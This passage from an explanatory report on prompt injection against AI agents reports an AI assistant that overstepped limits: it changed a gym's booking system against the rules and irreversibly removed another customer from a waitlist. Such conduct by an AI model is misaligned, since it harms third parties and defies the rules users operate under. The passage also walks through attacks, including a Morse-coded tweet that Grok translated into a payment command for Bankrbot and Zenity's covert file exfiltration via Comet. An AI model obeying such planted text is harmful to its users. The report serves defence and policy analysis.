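The $150,000 theft happened on 4 May 2026 and involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. A service called Bankr had automatically created a cryptocurrency wallet for Grok's account, and Bankr's program, Bankrbot, carried out transfers on instructions posted on X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a digital token that unlocked its transfer functions.

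According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, which treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens. CryptoSlate couldn't check the original message because it had been deleted. Bankr's founder says about 80% of the money came back.

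Grok only wrote a reply here, so it wasn't acting as a browser agent. But one program passed a request to another, as in the Amazon purchase that Atlas made through Rufus. The danger came from letting a Morse code translation authorise a payment, not from the translation itself.

A far larger theft involved AI but doesn't count as a case of this kind. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes how attackers broke into the cryptocurrency exchange that October. They used a fake job interview to get malware onto an engineer's computer, and from there used an internal AI tool to help take control of two other engineers' computers. Binance's account doesn't mention planted instructions or a browser agent.

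One of the two main explanations for the lack of large losses is that attackers have had little reason to try. Google points out that prompt injection used to be difficult, and that AI systems often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably even after an attacker had taken control. Google expects attacks to increase now that agents are more capable and attackers can automate more of their work.

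The other is that losses go unnoticed. In Zenity's calendar attack on Comet, the user still got the expected answer while the agent sent files to the researchers. An agent that acts through the user's account also leaves records that look like the user's own activity. A $3 payment or a copied document could easily go unnoticed this way, but somebody would probably investigate a loss of $1 million. Large losses are therefore probably rare so far, while the number of small ones is unknown.

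### What public authorities advise

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C doubted that prompt injection would ever go away. He advises developers to use fixed rules outside the model to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also advises against trusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

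One rule he recommends is to limit a model's powers to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While an agent reads a patient's review on the dental clinic's website, for example, it should be able to do only what that patient could, so it couldn't cancel someone else's booking. This would be very effective, but an agent that reads the whole page would be unable to move the user's own appointment. The masking designs described earlier are one way around this, because they hide the review unless the task requires it.

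David C also advises developers to log failed actions, because an attacker usually needs several attempts and the early failures may give a warning. His concern comes partly from the history of attacks that slipped commands into website databases. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and safer methods became normal only after about a decade of breaches.

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian agency wrote it with the NCSC, two US agencies, and the cybersecurity centres of Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses, and it covers AI agents in general. Its main recommendations are:

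- Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and introduce them gradually.
- Never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data.
- Require human approval for actions that would be costly or hard to reverse.
- Let the system's designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, and never the agent.
- Keep agents from changing the logs of their own activity.

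The agencies give this advice because of how much damage a hijacked agent could do with its permissions, and because security tests for agents are immature. In their example, a purchasing agent has access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent could use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and the records would look normal.

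Taken literally, the first recommendation rules out many of the tasks companies sell these agents for, including reading email and shopping. Even rescheduling a dental check-up involves some health information. The fourth recommendation conflicts with products in which a model decides whether to ask the user, such as Claude in Chrome's side panel in its default mode.

In August 2026, the Australian agency repeated its advice after an incident that involved no attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that a user's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change.

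In January 2026, CAISI, an AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of AI agents (CAISI, 2026). It gave hijacking as one of its reasons and warned that such risks could affect public safety and consumer confidence. CAISI was gathering evidence, so it didn't tell organisations what to do.

The European standards body ETSI has published basic security requirements for AI models and systems in general. David C matched his advice to them, and the six agencies list them as further reading.

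### Should organisations block AI browsers?

Gartner, a research and consulting company, advised organisations in December 2025 to block AI browsers. This was the company's opinion, not an official rule. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* cited this advice after Zenity's Black Hat presentation in August 2026 and concluded that using any AI browser was probably unwise.

One argument against a complete ban is that newer models resist far more attacks in the companies' own tests than the models available when Gartner gave its advice. A ban may also lead employees who find agents useful to use unapproved ones through personal accounts, where their employer can't limit which websites the agents visit or keep logs.

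A ban is also harder to define than it was in 2025. Atlas no longer exists, and agents now come as extensions, desktop apps and built-in features of Chrome and Edge. An organisation that blocked only separate AI browsers would miss most of these agents.

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that US government agencies could benefit greatly from AI agents but often avoid them because of security fears. It quotes CAISI's view that such concerns "hinder adoption today" and wants better security standards.

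Despite these arguments, agents aren't safe for every account, because the strongest attackers in tests still get past the newer models. A narrower rule would probably work better than a complete ban. Staff could use an approved agent for research on public websites without logging in, and the organisation could block it from email, payments and customer records. This would fit the six agencies' advice and give employees less reason to look for their own tools.

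### How companies share what they find

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and Google has one for its AI products. SC Media reports that Zenity tested products from five companies, that only Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported, and that Google paid the researchers $1,000. The others replied that they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew about them or didn't think them worth fixing.

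Google paid more for its part of BragJack, the attack through a malicious extension, perhaps because it exploited conventional programming mistakes. Trent (2026) notes in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the Chrome and Edge flaws also received CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue of software flaws. An attack that uses only a web page's content to manipulate a model is harder to catalogue, because there may be no single faulty piece of code to fix.

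Shared tests are another way to exchange findings. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI worked on the resulting paper and receives the contest data, including the attack methods, to improve its own tests.

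Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. Companies with more resistant models may therefore know of attacks that would be especially dangerous to their competitors' customers. Sharing these attacks privately would help those competitors prepare, whereas publishing them in full could help criminals before the competitors are ready.

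Competitors also publish joint papers, such as the 2025 study of 12 defences described earlier. Security companies share more immediate warnings. Unit 42 gave its findings to the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group. Unit 42 and Zscaler both published the addresses of malicious sites so that others could block them.

### No reliable record of incidents

There is still no shared register of confirmed attacks on agents. The six agencies acknowledge that existing catalogues may miss threats specific to agents, and ask AI developers and governments to work together to compile the information.

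The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news articles, but its AI-generated summaries can be misleading. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) lists the scams Zscaler reported as causing financial losses, but Zscaler confirmed payments by agents only in its own test. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes Zenity's demonstrations as "causing significant harm". Counting these entries would overstate the number of victims, and the monitor would also miss any theft that no journalist reported.

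A better register would record whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction or somebody only found it, and what the victim lost. It would also list the product, its version and the agent's permissions. The companies would have to supply much of this information, because outsiders can't see most private emails or blocked actions. The companies' attack success rates come from tests, so even a regular count of attacks detected in real use would be a considerable improvement.
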